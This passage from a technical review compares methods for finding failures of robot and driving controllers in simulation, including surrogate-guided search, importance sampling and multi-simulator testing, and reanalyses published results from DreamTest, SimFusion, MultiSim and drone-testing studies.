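Either method can concentrate its samples in one region, as guided search does. A normal distribution has a single peak, so the cross-entropy method may settle on one failure mode and give the others very large weights. Corso and colleagues list safeguards such as limiting the largest weight or combining the estimate with one from ordinary random sampling. Testers can also use a controller's training log to help decide where to sample.

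### Where the probabilities come from

All these methods need a credible p(x), and for most robots nobody has one. Lee and colleagues had radar records of real flights, but even they judged that sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are rarer than their model predicts, because pilots receive traffic alerts that the simulator left out. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average and deviate independently at each step, regardless of what the car does. A real pedestrian looking at a phone stays distracted for several seconds, so a long series of careless movements is much more likely than the model predicts. For a robot arm, a tester would need to know how often a bowl stands behind a plate or a lamp casts a reflection in the homes where people will use it.

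An error in these probabilities causes an error in the estimated failure rate. If pedestrians step out late in 3% of crossings rather than 1%, the failure rate in the first importance-sampling example is 0.006 instead of 0.002, even though the simulated runs are the same. Importance sampling makes it easy to check the effect of different probabilities, because p(x) affects only the weights. A tester can recalculate the estimate for a different city or a more pessimistic assumption without running the simulator again, as long as the original runs included enough of the scenarios that the new assumption makes common.

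## How many distinct failures each finds, and under what conditions

Random sampling finds each kind of failure in proportion to how common it is. A guided search is worth using only if it finds more kinds of failure than random sampling would with the same amount of computation. Most studies count failures, fewer check whether the failures differ, and almost none include the computation used to produce the surrogate model's training data.

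### New failures in 50 runs

Xu and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of surrogates, a test-generation experiment with their world model, DreamTest. The experiment used the parking, humanoid and driving controllers. Each method proposed 50 scenarios, which the simulator ran once each. A failure counted only if its scenario did not match a failure in the training log. Xu and colleagues repeated every search ten times.

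Each surrogate was paired with up to three kinds of search. Ranking selects the 50 riskiest of 3,000 random scenarios, while the genetic algorithm and the hill climber start from logged failures. The hill climber relies on saliency, so it works only with DreamTest and INDAGO's classifier. Each surrogate was also tested both as a single model and as an ensemble of ten with averaged scores.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
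|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest ensemble, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest ensemble, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest ensemble, hill climber | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best ensemble of an older surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Single DreamTest model, best search | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Best single older surrogate | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| INDAGO-Nexus | 5.7 | not run | not run |
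| Random testing | 0.5 | 4.0 or fewer | 0.7 or fewer |

(The paper's text gives 10.8 for the best single older surrogate on the humanoid, but its table has a polynomial model at 11.7.)

With its best setting, DreamTest found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures than the best older surrogate. The differences are statistically significant for parking (p = 0.019) and driving (p = 0.005) but not for the humanoid (p = 0.10).

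These figures use whichever search turned out best for each task. No search was best on all three, so a team that chose one in advance could do worse. With ranking, DreamTest found 6.6 new parking failures, fewer than the 11.2 that INDAGO's classifier found with the genetic algorithm. With the hill climber, it found 4.7 in the driving task, fewer than the 6.8 from radial basis functions with ranking.

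Averaging ten models also accounts for much of the improvement. On the humanoid, it raised DreamTest's best result from 12.7 to 21.5 failures. Replacing the best single older surrogate with a single DreamTest model added only one failure. Ten copies of INDAGO's classifier found more failures than one DreamTest model on both parking and the humanoid.

INDAGO-Nexus uses a single copy of that classifier, so its 5.7 new parking failures are better compared with the 5.4 that INDAGO found using a single classifier and the ordinary genetic algorithm than with 14.5. Adding a diversity objective therefore barely changed the number of new failures. In the experiments of Bartlett and colleagues, INDAGO-Nexus's advantage over INDAGO on this task was that it found more distinct failures.

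The comparison also includes MDPFuzz, which runs every candidate scenario in the simulator and keeps those with unfamiliar sequences of states. On parking, it found 0.5 new failures per search when guided by unfamiliarity and 0.7 without that guidance, about the same as random testing. Fifty runs are probably too few for MDPFuzz to learn from its own simulations which sequences are unfamiliar. Mazouni and colleagues used 5,000 runs for their diversity-driven searches.

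In the driving task, random testing found far fewer failures than expected from the log. Xu and colleagues re-ran logged roads and measured a 12.8% failure rate. At that rate, 500 random roads over ten searches should have produced about 64 failures, but random testing found at most seven, and that gap is too large to be chance. The generator probably produces easier roads than those in the log. This would also explain why only 24% of DreamTest's top-ranked roads failed, although its precision on re-run logged roads averaged 42%. If the true rate for random roads were 12.8%, random testing would match most of the older surrogates. The parking comparison is more reliable, because the 0.5 failures found agree with the 0.7 expected from the log.

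New failures can still repeat the same behaviour, so Xu and colleagues also grouped the execution traces and compared how many groups each search reached. With ranking, DreamTest reached the most groups on parking and the humanoid at almost every setting from 2 to 40 total groups. With the hill climber, it had a large lead on parking, but the results were close on the other two tasks.

The main exception is the driving task with the genetic algorithm, where 33.0 of DreamTest's 36.8 failures were copies from the log and the 3.8 new ones covered only 1.1 groups. With ranking, the same surrogate ensemble found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups, more than four times as many groups as with the genetic algorithm.

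### Many failures in few groups

All the leading methods in that experiment use surrogates, so it can't show whether a surrogate narrows the search compared with simulating every candidate. The SimFusion study by Sorokin and colleagues makes this comparison with two NSGA-II searches. One, a baseline for their own tool, used the interval rule of Jodat and colleagues, which simulates only the scenarios whose predicted verdict is uncertain. The other simulated every scenario in high fidelity.

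The study tests emergency braking, a cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the tested car's lane, and a motorway lane change, which uses the FrenetiX motion planner. The searches lasted 3 hours for braking, 2.5 for the cut-in and 6 for the lane change, with six repetitions. Sorokin and colleagues used HDBSCAN to group the failures by features of each run, such as the smallest distance, the top speed and the hardest braking.

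| Test | Search | Scenarios examined | Failures | Failure groups covered | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Plain | 360 | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| Emergency braking | Surrogate | 310 | 164 | 11% | 91% |
| Cut-in | Plain | 320 | 129 | 83% | 32% |
| Cut-in | Surrogate | 825 | 88 | 17% | 7% |
| Lane change | Plain | 70 | 16 | 77% | 48% |
| Lane change | Surrogate | 267 | 37 | 55% | 54% |

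The surrogate search found more than twice as many failures in two of the three tests, but it covered fewer groups in all three. In the braking test, it found 164 failures but missed almost nine tenths of the known groups.

The paper's results for the lane-change test are inconsistent. According to the text, the surrogate search covered more failure groups than the single-simulator searches, but in the table the surrogate search covered 55% and the plain high-fidelity search covered 77%. The figures here are from the table.

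The study probably calculated entropy over only the groups that each method reached, because by the usual definition a method that reaches only 11% of the groups can't have an entropy of 91%. If so, a search can have high entropy by spreading its failures evenly over very few groups, so coverage is the safer measure.

In the braking test, the surrogate search found more failures than the plain search, although it examined fewer scenarios in three hours (310 compared with 360). Its predictions therefore saved little or no time, so skipped simulations can't explain the extra failures. More than half of its scenarios failed, compared with a fifth in the plain search. It may have settled early in one region where failures are dense, which would explain both the high failure count and the low coverage.

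In the other two tests, the predictions did replace many simulations. At the plain search's average time per scenario, 2.5 hours is enough for about 316 cut-in simulations, so the surrogate's predictions must have replaced simulation for most of the 825 scenarios. The search with the surrogate still found about a third fewer failures than the plain search, though the counts varied between runs, from 15 to 125 with the surrogate and from 59 to 182 without it. In the lane-change test, where each scenario took the plain search more than five minutes, using the surrogate increased the number of failures found from 16 to 37.

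These are averages of only six runs, and the surrogate learned from a small dataset. Sorokin and colleagues collected 592 scenarios in total for the three tests, whereas DreamTest had thousands of episodes for each controller. The results show that a surrogate can severely narrow a search, but a better-trained one might narrow it less.

### MAP-Elites against a surrogate

No published experiment appears to have run both MAP-Elites and a surrogate-guided search on the same system, with the same budget, and counted the distinct failures each found. The closest comparisons also vary something besides the search method.

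In a test of Apollo, Cheng and colleagues found more diverse violations with BehAVExplor than with existing tools, including the surrogate method SAMOTA. BehAVExplor, however, doesn't fill a grid as MAP-Elites does.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which seven test generators placed box-shaped obstacles in the path of a simulated drone. The drone flew with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and a test succeeded if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Each tool could simulate 200 tests on each of six missions.

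DeepHyperion-UAV used illumination search, which fills the cells of a feature map as MAP-Elites does. WOGAN-UAV used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. It learns from the tests it has run and, unlike a surrogate that only scores candidates, generates new tests likely to bring the drone close to an obstacle.

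WOGAN-UAV came first with 53.69 points, and DeepHyperion-UAV came fourth with 21.31. But DeepHyperion-UAV won one of the two hardest missions, with 7.74 points against 2.35. It also finished slightly ahead of AmbieGen (18.47 points). AmbieGen uses a hand-made surrogate, a path-planning program that rates a test as harder when the route around the obstacles is longer.

These points don't measure distinct failures. A test earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 metres, 2 if it comes within 1 metre and 1 if it comes within 1.5 metres. Its score is then

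10 × points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes).

A two-minute flight that earns 5 points scores 6.25 with two obstacles but 2.78 with three. The organisers evaluated up to 20 tests per tool and mission, gave each remaining test half the average score, and reduced the total according to the share of nearly identical flights. The total therefore rewards large sets of tests. WOGAN-UAV submitted 414 over the six missions and DeepHyperion-UAV submitted 83. A tool that found one good example of each of ten failures could score lower than a tool that found 80 moderately different examples of two failures.

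In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) later added a more conventional surrogate to the same comparison. Their neural network takes ten numbers describing the width, height, position and rotation of two obstacles, and predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. They trained it on a single straight flight. To test a new mission, they pick one segment of its route, then shift and rotate the map until that segment matches the training flight.

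The search also combines prediction with variety. It first generates random obstacle layouts and keeps those with the smallest predicted distances. It then replaces some of them with layouts that make the set more varied and still have a predicted distance below 1.5 metres. Only the final set goes to the simulator.

Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the competition scores for three missions that appeared in every edition from 2024 to 2026. The table shows the results with a budget of 200 simulations per mission.

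| Mission | Illumination search (DeepHyperion-UAV) | Generative network (WOGAN-UAV) | Clearance predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS2 | 1.22 | 12.55 | 18.27 |
| CS4 | 7.74 | 2.35 | 20.32 |
| CS5 | 1.08 | 8.40 | 19.21 |

The clearance predictor won every mission, and simulation confirmed 53 of the 60 tests the organisers' rules would have evaluated. But the comparison is unequal, because the predictor's training data took 2,716 simulations that don't count towards the budget, more than 13 times the 200 runs allowed per mission. Shrinah and colleagues could also study the earlier entries and results, while the competitors built their tools before the contest.

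Under the 2026 competition rules, which measured variety in more detail, the clearance predictor produced the most varied obstacle layouts of the four tools on all three missions. But its flight paths ranked third in variety on CS2 and last on CS4 and CS5. Shrinah and colleagues suggest that its obstacles were small and stayed close to one segment of the route, so the drone made similar small detours. Varied scenarios also failed to produce varied behaviour in Biagiola and Tonella's driving task.

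### Counting the training data

The drone study raises the question of whether a surrogate's training runs should count towards the budget. DreamTest's parking experiment shows how much the answer matters.

At a failure rate of 1.4%, 50 random parking runs should find

50 × 0.014 = 0.7 failures.

DreamTest found 14.5, or about 20 times as many. But it learned from a log of 5,099 episodes. If a team had to run those episodes for the purpose, the full cost would be 5,149 runs, and the same number of random runs should find

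5,149 × 0.014 ≈ 72 failures.

The surrogate's advantage in this experiment therefore depends on having a log that requires no extra simulation. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has one, because its training produces the episodes. Driving software with hand-written planning rules has no such log, so its testers have to simulate the surrogate's training data or collect it some other way.

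This calculation slightly underrates the surrogate because it omits any failures found while generating the training data. If the team generated that data by running the finished controller on random scenarios, the 5,099 training runs would find about 71 failures. The guided search would add 14.5, for a total of about 86. That is 19% more than random testing alone would find, not 20 times as many.

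In general, suppose that a team makes L random training runs and n guided runs, that a share p of random runs fail, and that a share h of guided runs fail. The team finds pL + hn failures with the surrogate and p(L + n) without it. The difference is

n(h − p).

With only 50 guided runs, even a very good surrogate adds few failures. More guided runs add more, but h will fall as the search runs out of failures the surrogate can predict.

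The table compares the failures from the guided runs with those expected from random testing, first without and then with the training runs in the budget. It omits the driving task because that task's random failure rate is unclear.

| System | Training runs | Guided runs | Found by guided runs | Random, same number of guided runs | Random, training runs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5,099 | 50 | 14.5 | 0.7 | 72 |
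| Humanoid | 12,000 | 50 | 21.5 | 3.3 | 795 |
| Drone | 2,716 | 900 | 375 | 88 | 353 |

The drone result is different because Shrinah and colleagues used one surrogate for 900 simulations across three missions and two budgets. About 42% of those simulations brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% of the training runs. Over the 900 guided runs, the surrogate saved about as many simulations as its training data had required. The 265 close approaches in the training runs all occurred on the training flight, so they don't help a team that wants to test the other missions.

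The estimate for random testing is uncertain because the 10% comes from the training flight, and the same generator might do better or worse on other missions. The generator also isn't fully random, since it balances features such as how far an obstacle intrudes into the flight path. Shrinah and colleagues believe purely random placement would find far fewer close approaches.

In the SimFusion study's braking test, the surrogate search took 66 seconds per failure, against 142 for the plain search. The surrogate's figure rises to 99 seconds when Sorokin and colleagues include data collection and training, spread over six searches, which implies about nine hours of preparation. A team that ran only one three-hour surrogate search would therefore need 12 hours to find 164 failures, while a plain search that kept up its usual rate would find about 300 in that time. The surrogate would need three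 searches to find more failures than the plain search in the same total time, and its failures would still cover fewer groups.

These sums don't count distinct failures, and a large random sample has another advantage in finding those. By the 3/p rule, 5,149 random runs have a 95% chance of finding any given kind of failure that occurs at least once in about 1,700 runs. Fifty guided runs offer no such guarantee, because the surrogate may wrongly predict that all examples of that kind will pass.

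### How rare failures are

A surrogate can help most when failures are rare. If a share p of random tests fail, even a perfect surrogate can find at most 1/p times as many failures per simulation, since every test would then fail. This limit is about 71 times for the parking controller and 15 times for the humanoid. DreamTest found failures at about 21 times the random rate for the parking controller and about 6.5 times for the humanoid, using the random rates expected from the re-run logs.

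The same limit applies to a plain search that already finds failures easily. In the cut-in test, 40% of the plain search's scenarios failed, so a perfect choice of simulations could have raised that rate at most 2.5 times, and nearly all the additional failures might have been repeats. When failures are that common, searching for variety makes more sense than improving prediction, because the developer already has enough failures to inspect and lacks only the unusual ones.

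The humanoid fell in about 6.6% of re-run scenarios, but some ways of falling may still be rare. A surrogate trained mostly on ordinary falls may predict those well but predict poorly a kind of fall that appears only twice in the log. The overall failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how many kinds of failure random testing would miss.

### How long a run takes

A surrogate saves simulations but takes time to train and search. Xu and colleagues report that one parking model takes about 20 minutes to train, so training ten in sequence takes over three hours. The hill climber needs another 30 to 60 minutes, bringing the total to about four hours. At its 1.4% failure rate, random testing would need about 1,040 runs to find 14.5 failures, which would also take about four hours if each run lasted 14 seconds. DreamTest would be faster only if runs lasted longer than that.

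Ramai (2025) reports in *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a parking test typically takes 40 seconds, and up to five minutes in some cases. At 40 seconds each, the 1,040 random runs would take more than 11 hours. A team that tests the same controller repeatedly could also reuse the models, which would further favor the surrogate.

Methods given the same number of runs can take very different amounts of time. On the driving task, DreamTest with ranking completed its 50 runs in less than half an hour. The hill climber took 30 to 40 hours because it repeatedly failed to construct valid roads near the logged failures. In 30 hours, a tester could run about 3,000 random roads. Even if only one in 100 made the car fail, the tester would find 30 failures, compared with the hill climber's 4.7.

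In the lane-change test, by contrast, each scenario took more than five minutes to simulate, so the plain search could examine only 70 in six hours. Replacing simulations with a surrogate's predictions more than doubled the number of failures found but didn't improve coverage. Long simulation times are therefore a reason to use a surrogate, but not to let it guide the search alone.

### How many parameters the scenarios have

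Random runs can cover the search domain well when there are few parameters, as they did in the valet-parking study. But the failure rate matters more than the number of parameters. Random testing finds failures more often in the humanoid test, which has 47 parameters, than in the parking test, which has 24. Many small changes to the starting pose can make the humanoid fall, while a parking failure seems to require a less common combination of parameter values.

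More parameters also make a surrogate harder to train, because the same number of runs covers less of the search domain. Shrinah and colleagues used symmetry to reduce this problem. A drone should pass an obstacle in much the same way whether it is flying north or east, so shifting and rotating the map allows the same training data to be used for both cases.

The symmetry is only approximate. The surrogate's root mean square error in predicted distance was 0.50 metres on new data from the training flight, 0.71 on CS4, 1.35 on CS2 and 1.46 on CS5. The route crosses the obstacle area once on CS4, twice on CS2 and three times on CS5. On CS2 and CS5, an obstacle placed beside one segment could therefore affect the drone again on a later segment, a situation absent from the surrogate's training data.

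The SimFusion results don't show a clear effect of the number of parameters. The surrogate search covered a smaller share of the failure groups than the plain search did, by 49 percentage points in the braking test (three parameters), 66 in the cut-in test (four) and 22 in the lane-change test (at least ten). The tests also differ in run time, driving software and how common failures are, so the number of parameters may not explain why the gap varies.

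### How accurate the surrogate is

Better predictions often produce more failures. Ramai replaced INDAGO's neural network with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Precision on the parking task rose from 10% to 44%. With the new surrogate, the genetic algorithm found an average of 17.66 failures instead of 14.98, and its coverage of the groups of scenarios rose from 43.5% to 82.5%. Greater accuracy therefore increased the number of failures slightly and their variety much more.

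Montero González (2025), in *Surrogate Reloaded*, tried a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, on the same controller. With this network, the search found 27.8% more failures than with INDAGO's, and more varied ones, although the Bayesian network was not significantly better on two standard measures of overall prediction quality. The increase in failures found was larger than XGBoost's, despite a much smaller gain in accuracy.

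Both studies are bachelor's theses from Delft and used only the parking task. They compared a tuned new model with the original version of INDAGO's network, so some of the improvement may come from the tuning. Xu and colleagues gave every type of surrogate the same number of tuning trials.

Their results also show that a surrogate's accuracy on a test set does not reliably predict how many failures a search will find with it. In the driving task, INDAGO's regressor was the least accurate of the six surrogates, but the genetic algorithm found the most new failures with it (6.7, against 3.8 for DreamTest), although the difference was not statistically significant. On the humanoid, a polynomial model predicted failures better than INDAGO's classifier, but the classifier's ensemble found more failures. According to Xu and colleagues, a later version of INDAGO-Nexus compared five types of surrogate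 on the same three controllers and found that the best type depended on the task.

A surrogate can be useful even when its errors are about as large as the distances it has to distinguish, because it only has to move enough dangerous layouts to the top of the list. On CS5, the clearance predictor's typical error was 1.46 metres, almost as large as the 1.5-metre limit for a close approach. About 42% of its tests on that mission succeeded, compared with 49% on CS4, where the predictions were most accurate.

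### Where the search starts

Starting from known failures helped the hill climber on parking, where it found 14.5 new failures, more than twice the 6.6 found by ranking random scenarios. A small change to a known parking failure often produced another failure that was not in the log.

On the humanoid, the three searches found almost the same number of failures, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the driving task, starting from known failures worked poorly because the genetic algorithm mostly returned copies of them and the hill climber had difficulty generating valid roads near them. Ranking, which starts from random roads, found about three times as many new failures as the genetic algorithm.

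The best starting point therefore depends on the controller, and a tester may not know it in advance. The tester can check with little computation by splitting the first simulations between searches that start from logged failures and ones that start from random scenarios. If most failures found from the logged starting points are copies or produce the same behaviour, the remaining runs should start from random scenarios.

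## Whether a failure in one simulator appears in another

A test can fail because the simulator modelled something badly, such as the grip of the tyres, rather than because the driving software made a mistake. A failure of this kind, which would not happen on a road, is called a simulator artefact. The easiest way to look for artefacts is to rerun the failing scenario in another simulator. In the SimFusion study's emergency-braking test, a plain search in CARLA found 76 failures on average. Replaying them in the simple kinematic simulator, at 16 seconds each, would take about 20 minutes. Repeating them with a real car would need a test track, a dummy pedestrian and a safety driver.

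Checking a failure in a second simulator works only if the two simulators have different flaws. If neither models worn brakes, both can produce the same wrong result. When their results differ, the difference doesn't show which simulator is wrong. For example, a simulator that gives the software the true positions of all objects can't reproduce a crash caused by the software failing to detect a pedestrian, even if that crash is realistic.

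### How simulators differ

Two simulators can differ in sensing, physics and timing. In the emergency-braking test, Sorokin and colleagues compared CARLA, where the software must find the pedestrian in lidar data, with a simpler simulator that supplies the pedestrian's position. The simpler simulator also uses a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one, instead of CARLA's rigid-body physics. Timing matters because the simulator and the driving software constantly exchange data. If a camera image arrives late, the software steers for a position the car has already left.

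The same test can pass in one simulator and fail in another, even when the two are similarly complex. MultiSim, a tool that searches for failures in several simulators at once, uses BeamNG and two simpler driving simulators, Udacity and Donkey. Sorokin and colleagues found that on one 70-metre road with three bends, the same lane-keeping model stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey. They also noticed that the car couldn't steer as sharply in Udacity, which may explain why many failures occurred only in that simulator.

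### Verdicts that change when a test is repeated

A second simulator is of little use if the first one doesn't agree with itself. Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two forms. If f₁, …, fₙ are a scenario's fitness scores over n runs, its soft flakiness is

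max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ).

The scenario is hard flaky if some of these scores are above the failure threshold and others are at or below it. Suppose a car must stay more than 1 metre from a cyclist, and its smallest distance from the cyclist ranges from 0.4 to 1.3 metres over ten runs. The soft flakiness is 0.9 metres, and the scenario is hard flaky because the car fails in some runs and passes in others.

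Amini and colleagues tested five combinations of simulator and driving software, three in CARLA and two in BeamNG. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each combination, or 100 for the slowest, and ran every scenario ten times. Between 1% and 74% of scenarios were hard flaky, depending on the combination and the requirement. For 12 of the 17 pairs of combination and fitness function, at least one scenario's scores over its ten runs covered the whole range observed for that pair.

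The lowest rate came from a simple lane-keeping test with no other traffic. This fits with *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), which reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discards them. Discarding flaky tests would be a poor solution where they are common, because a car that hits a cyclist in one run out of ten may have a real defect. In one example from Amini and colleagues, the car hits a cyclist in one run and avoids the collision in another, and both runs look realistic. In another example, the car suddenly leaves the road and crashes into a building, which looks much more like an artefact.

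In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin looked for the causes of flaky tests, whose results change between runs of the same scenario. They ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data. Results changed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, they changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, but the driving software and scenarios also differed.

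These rates are not directly comparable with those of Amini and colleagues. Osikowicz and colleagues counted the violations of each requirement and called a scenario flaky if any count changed between runs. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others is flaky by this rule, although the car fails every time.

In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs began to differ within the first three observations the software received, so most of the variation started when the simulator set up the scene. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest that runs may differ because parallel tasks finish in a different order, rounding errors build up, or a program that schedules work by the real clock behaves differently on a slower computer. Small differences can have large effects. In one motorway scenario, another car sometimes pulled ahead before cutting in and caused a severe crash, and sometimes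 stayed behind and caused a milder one.

When a scenario's outcome varies between runs, the failure count depends on how many times each scenario runs and how many of those runs must fail. A scenario that fails in 10% of its runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. It would almost never count as a failure under the rule in Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, which requires more than half of ten runs to fail. Amini and colleagues compared random testing that ran each scenario once with a version that ran it several times and kept the worst score. The second version found between 12 and 888 more failures.

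Repeating every test takes a lot of simulation time, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a scenario's scores would vary across repeats. The classifiers reached F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 82% to 96% on three combinations. A tester could then repeat only the scenarios predicted to vary.

### How often a fast and a detailed simulator agree

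In the SimFusion study, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator. They tested Autoware Mini, a compact version of an open-source driving system, on emergency braking and cut-ins, and the FrenetiX motion planner on lane changes. The pass-or-fail result was the same in both simulators for 78.5% of Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of FrenetiX scenarios. Nearly all of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios, about ten, failed in both simulators.

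The paper doesn't state how the disagreements divide, but the split can be calculated from precision and recall figures in a footnote. These figures match the stated agreement rates only if the footnote swapped the two systems. With that correction, the results are approximately as follows.

| System | Both pass | Both fail | Only low-fidelity fails | Only high-fidelity fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
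| Autoware | 77% | 1.7% | 17% | 5% |
| FrenetiX | 61% | 1.7% | 24% | 13% |

This conflicts with the paper's text, where the more common disagreement is a failure that occurs only in the high-fidelity simulator. If the text is right, the last two columns should be swapped. Either way, only about 6% to 25% of the failures found in the first simulator also appeared in the second.

The overall agreement rates are also less impressive than they look, because two simulators that usually report a pass will often agree by chance. For Autoware, the table implies failure rates of about 18% in one simulator and 7% in the other. If the verdicts were unrelated, they would match in

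0.18 × 0.07 + 0.82 × 0.93 ≈ 78%

of scenarios, almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation for FrenetiX gives about 67%, which is more than the observed 62.3%. In these data, a failure in one simulator was therefore almost no evidence of a failure in the other.

This result may not apply to all scenarios, because Sorokin and colleagues mixed random scenarios with ones from an NSGA-II search to obtain enough failures, and a search guided by one simulator may have added failures specific to it. Flaky verdicts may also explain some of the disagreements, although Sorokin and colleagues re-ran scenarios in the high-fidelity simulators when outcomes were inconsistent, and their preliminary experiments showed little flakiness. The high flakiness rates that Amini and Osikowicz and their colleagues found are still a reason to repeat runs in both simulators before attributing a disagreement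 to the difference in fidelity.

### Choosing a simulator for each scenario

SimFusion tries to predict when the fast simulator's verdict is reliable:

1. Run a set of scenarios in both simulators and label each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. Train a classifier that estimates, from a scenario's parameters, the probability C(x) that the simulators will agree.
3. During the search, run a new scenario in the fast simulator if C(x) is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise.
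4. Use the resulting score to select parents, whichever simulator it came from.
5. After the search, repeat the fast simulator's failures in the detailed one and keep those that fail again.

Sorokin and colleagues argue that predicting whether simulators will agree is easier than predicting how the driving software will behave. Their classifiers had F1 scores of 0.87 for emergency braking and 0.86 for cut-ins, both with Autoware, and 0.75 for lane changes with FrenetiX. But agreement is common, so a classifier that always predicted it would score about 0.88 for Autoware and 0.77 for FrenetiX. When the lane-change classifier predicted agreement, it was correct 74% of the time, compared with a base rate of 62%. For Autoware, there is little sign that the predictions were better than the base rate.

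SimFusion nevertheless found more failures than a plain search in the detailed simulator. The table shows averages over six searches. The times per failure are the search budget divided by the average number of failures.

| Test | Failures: plain | Failures: SimFusion | Minutes per failure: plain | Minutes per failure: SimFusion | Groups covered: plain | Groups covered: SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
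| Emergency braking | 76 | 247 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 60% | 94% |
| Cut-in | 129 | 177 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 83% | 100% |
| Lane change | 16 | 44 | 22 | 8.2 | 77% | 88% |

SimFusion also found 1.6 times as many failures on average as the surrogate search in the same study and covered more groups in every test.

Faster simulation explains only part of this lead. In the emergency-braking test, SimFusion examined 14% more scenarios than the plain search but found more than three times as many failures. In the cut-in test, it examined slightly fewer scenarios but found more failures.

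The classifier doesn't explain most of SimFusion's lead either. When Sorokin and colleagues chose the simulator at random for each scenario, SimFusion's advantage over this version was only 17% for Autoware and 22% for FrenetiX. If the 17% applies to emergency braking, random choice would find about 211 failures there, far more than the plain search's 76. This makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that the gains come from the learned model rather than from combining two simulators. The results better fit another suggestion by Sorokin and colleagues, that each simulator scores the same scenarios differently and so leads the search to different scenarios.

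The reported times exclude the repeat runs after the search (step 5) and the collection of training data, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware. Spreading those 7.4 hours over six searches raises the time per emergency-braking failure from 44 to 62 seconds. A team that ran only one three-hour search would need 10.4 hours in total to find 247 failures, while a plain search at its usual rate would find about 264 in that time. SimFusion would be clearly ahead after a second search.

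SimFusion also misses some failures when it accepts a pass from the fast simulator. Sorokin and colleagues repeated a sample of these passes in the detailed simulator, and 20% failed in the emergency-braking test and 16% in the lane-change test. One might expect an error rate near 20% with a threshold of 0.8, which allows up to a one in five chance that the simulators disagree. Raising the threshold should reduce the number of missed failures, but more scenarios would then need the slower, detailed simulator.

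### Searching several simulators at once

SimFusion treats the detailed simulator as the reference. MultiSim treats its simulators as equals and looks for failures that occur in all of them. It runs every road in two simulators and gives it four scores:

- the car's largest distance from the lane centre in each simulator, which counts as two scores;
- the difference between these distances, which should be small;
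- the road's distance from earlier roads in the archive, which should be large.

A genetic algorithm then selects roads using all four scores. Sorokin and colleagues tested three lane-keeping models: DAVE-2, a convolutional network; ViT, a transformer; and TCP, which combines camera images with a planned path. They selected up to three failures from each cell of a feature map and ran each one five times in the simulator the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane all five times.

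On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim selected were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method that searches two simulators separately and then exchanges the results reached 65%. The comparison slightly favours MultiSim, because a failure from a single-simulator search had to repeat in both of the other simulators to count as valid.

Validity rates also varied widely around the average. With BeamNG and Donkey, the rate was 99% for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 25% for TCP. Udacity was the validation simulator for this pair. Its car couldn't steer as sharply, so it may have failed more easily on difficult roads. That would raise the validity rate without making the failures more realistic.

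Searches in a single simulator generally found more failures in total, and for DAVE-2 the best single-simulator search found about as many valid failures as MultiSim's best pair. A team can therefore also search one simulator and check the failures afterwards. Validation added little time in this study, taking a little over 25 hours compared with about 1,395 for the searches.

MultiSim can also use a surrogate model to predict whether the simulators will disagree about a road. Sorokin and colleagues trained the surrogate, a random forest, on earlier runs with BeamNG and Donkey. The search discards a road without running it if the predicted probability of disagreement is above 0.7.

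| Model | Valid failures: without surrogate | Valid failures: with surrogate | Validity rate: without | Validity rate: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| ViT | 15.5 | 15.8 | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| TCP | 4.1 | 8.3 | 25.9% | 44.3% |

The paper reports an average improvement of about 38%, but almost all of it comes from TCP, where the number of valid failures doubled from a low base. The surrogate could improve little for the other two models because nearly all their failures were already valid.

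MultiSim discards tests on which it predicts the two simulators will disagree. If only one simulator models a skid correctly, a real failure caused by skidding will look like a disagreement, and MultiSim may never run that test. SimFusion avoids this risk by sending predicted disagreements to the detailed simulator.

### Whether harder optimisation finds more artefacts

An optimiser searches for the most severe score, regardless of whether the software or the simulator caused it. If a flaw in the physics makes a car slide off a certain kind of bend, the search will keep returning to that kind of bend. Bhatt and colleagues saw a similar effect with surrogates, when their search drifted to extreme positions where the surrogate's predictions were meaningless.

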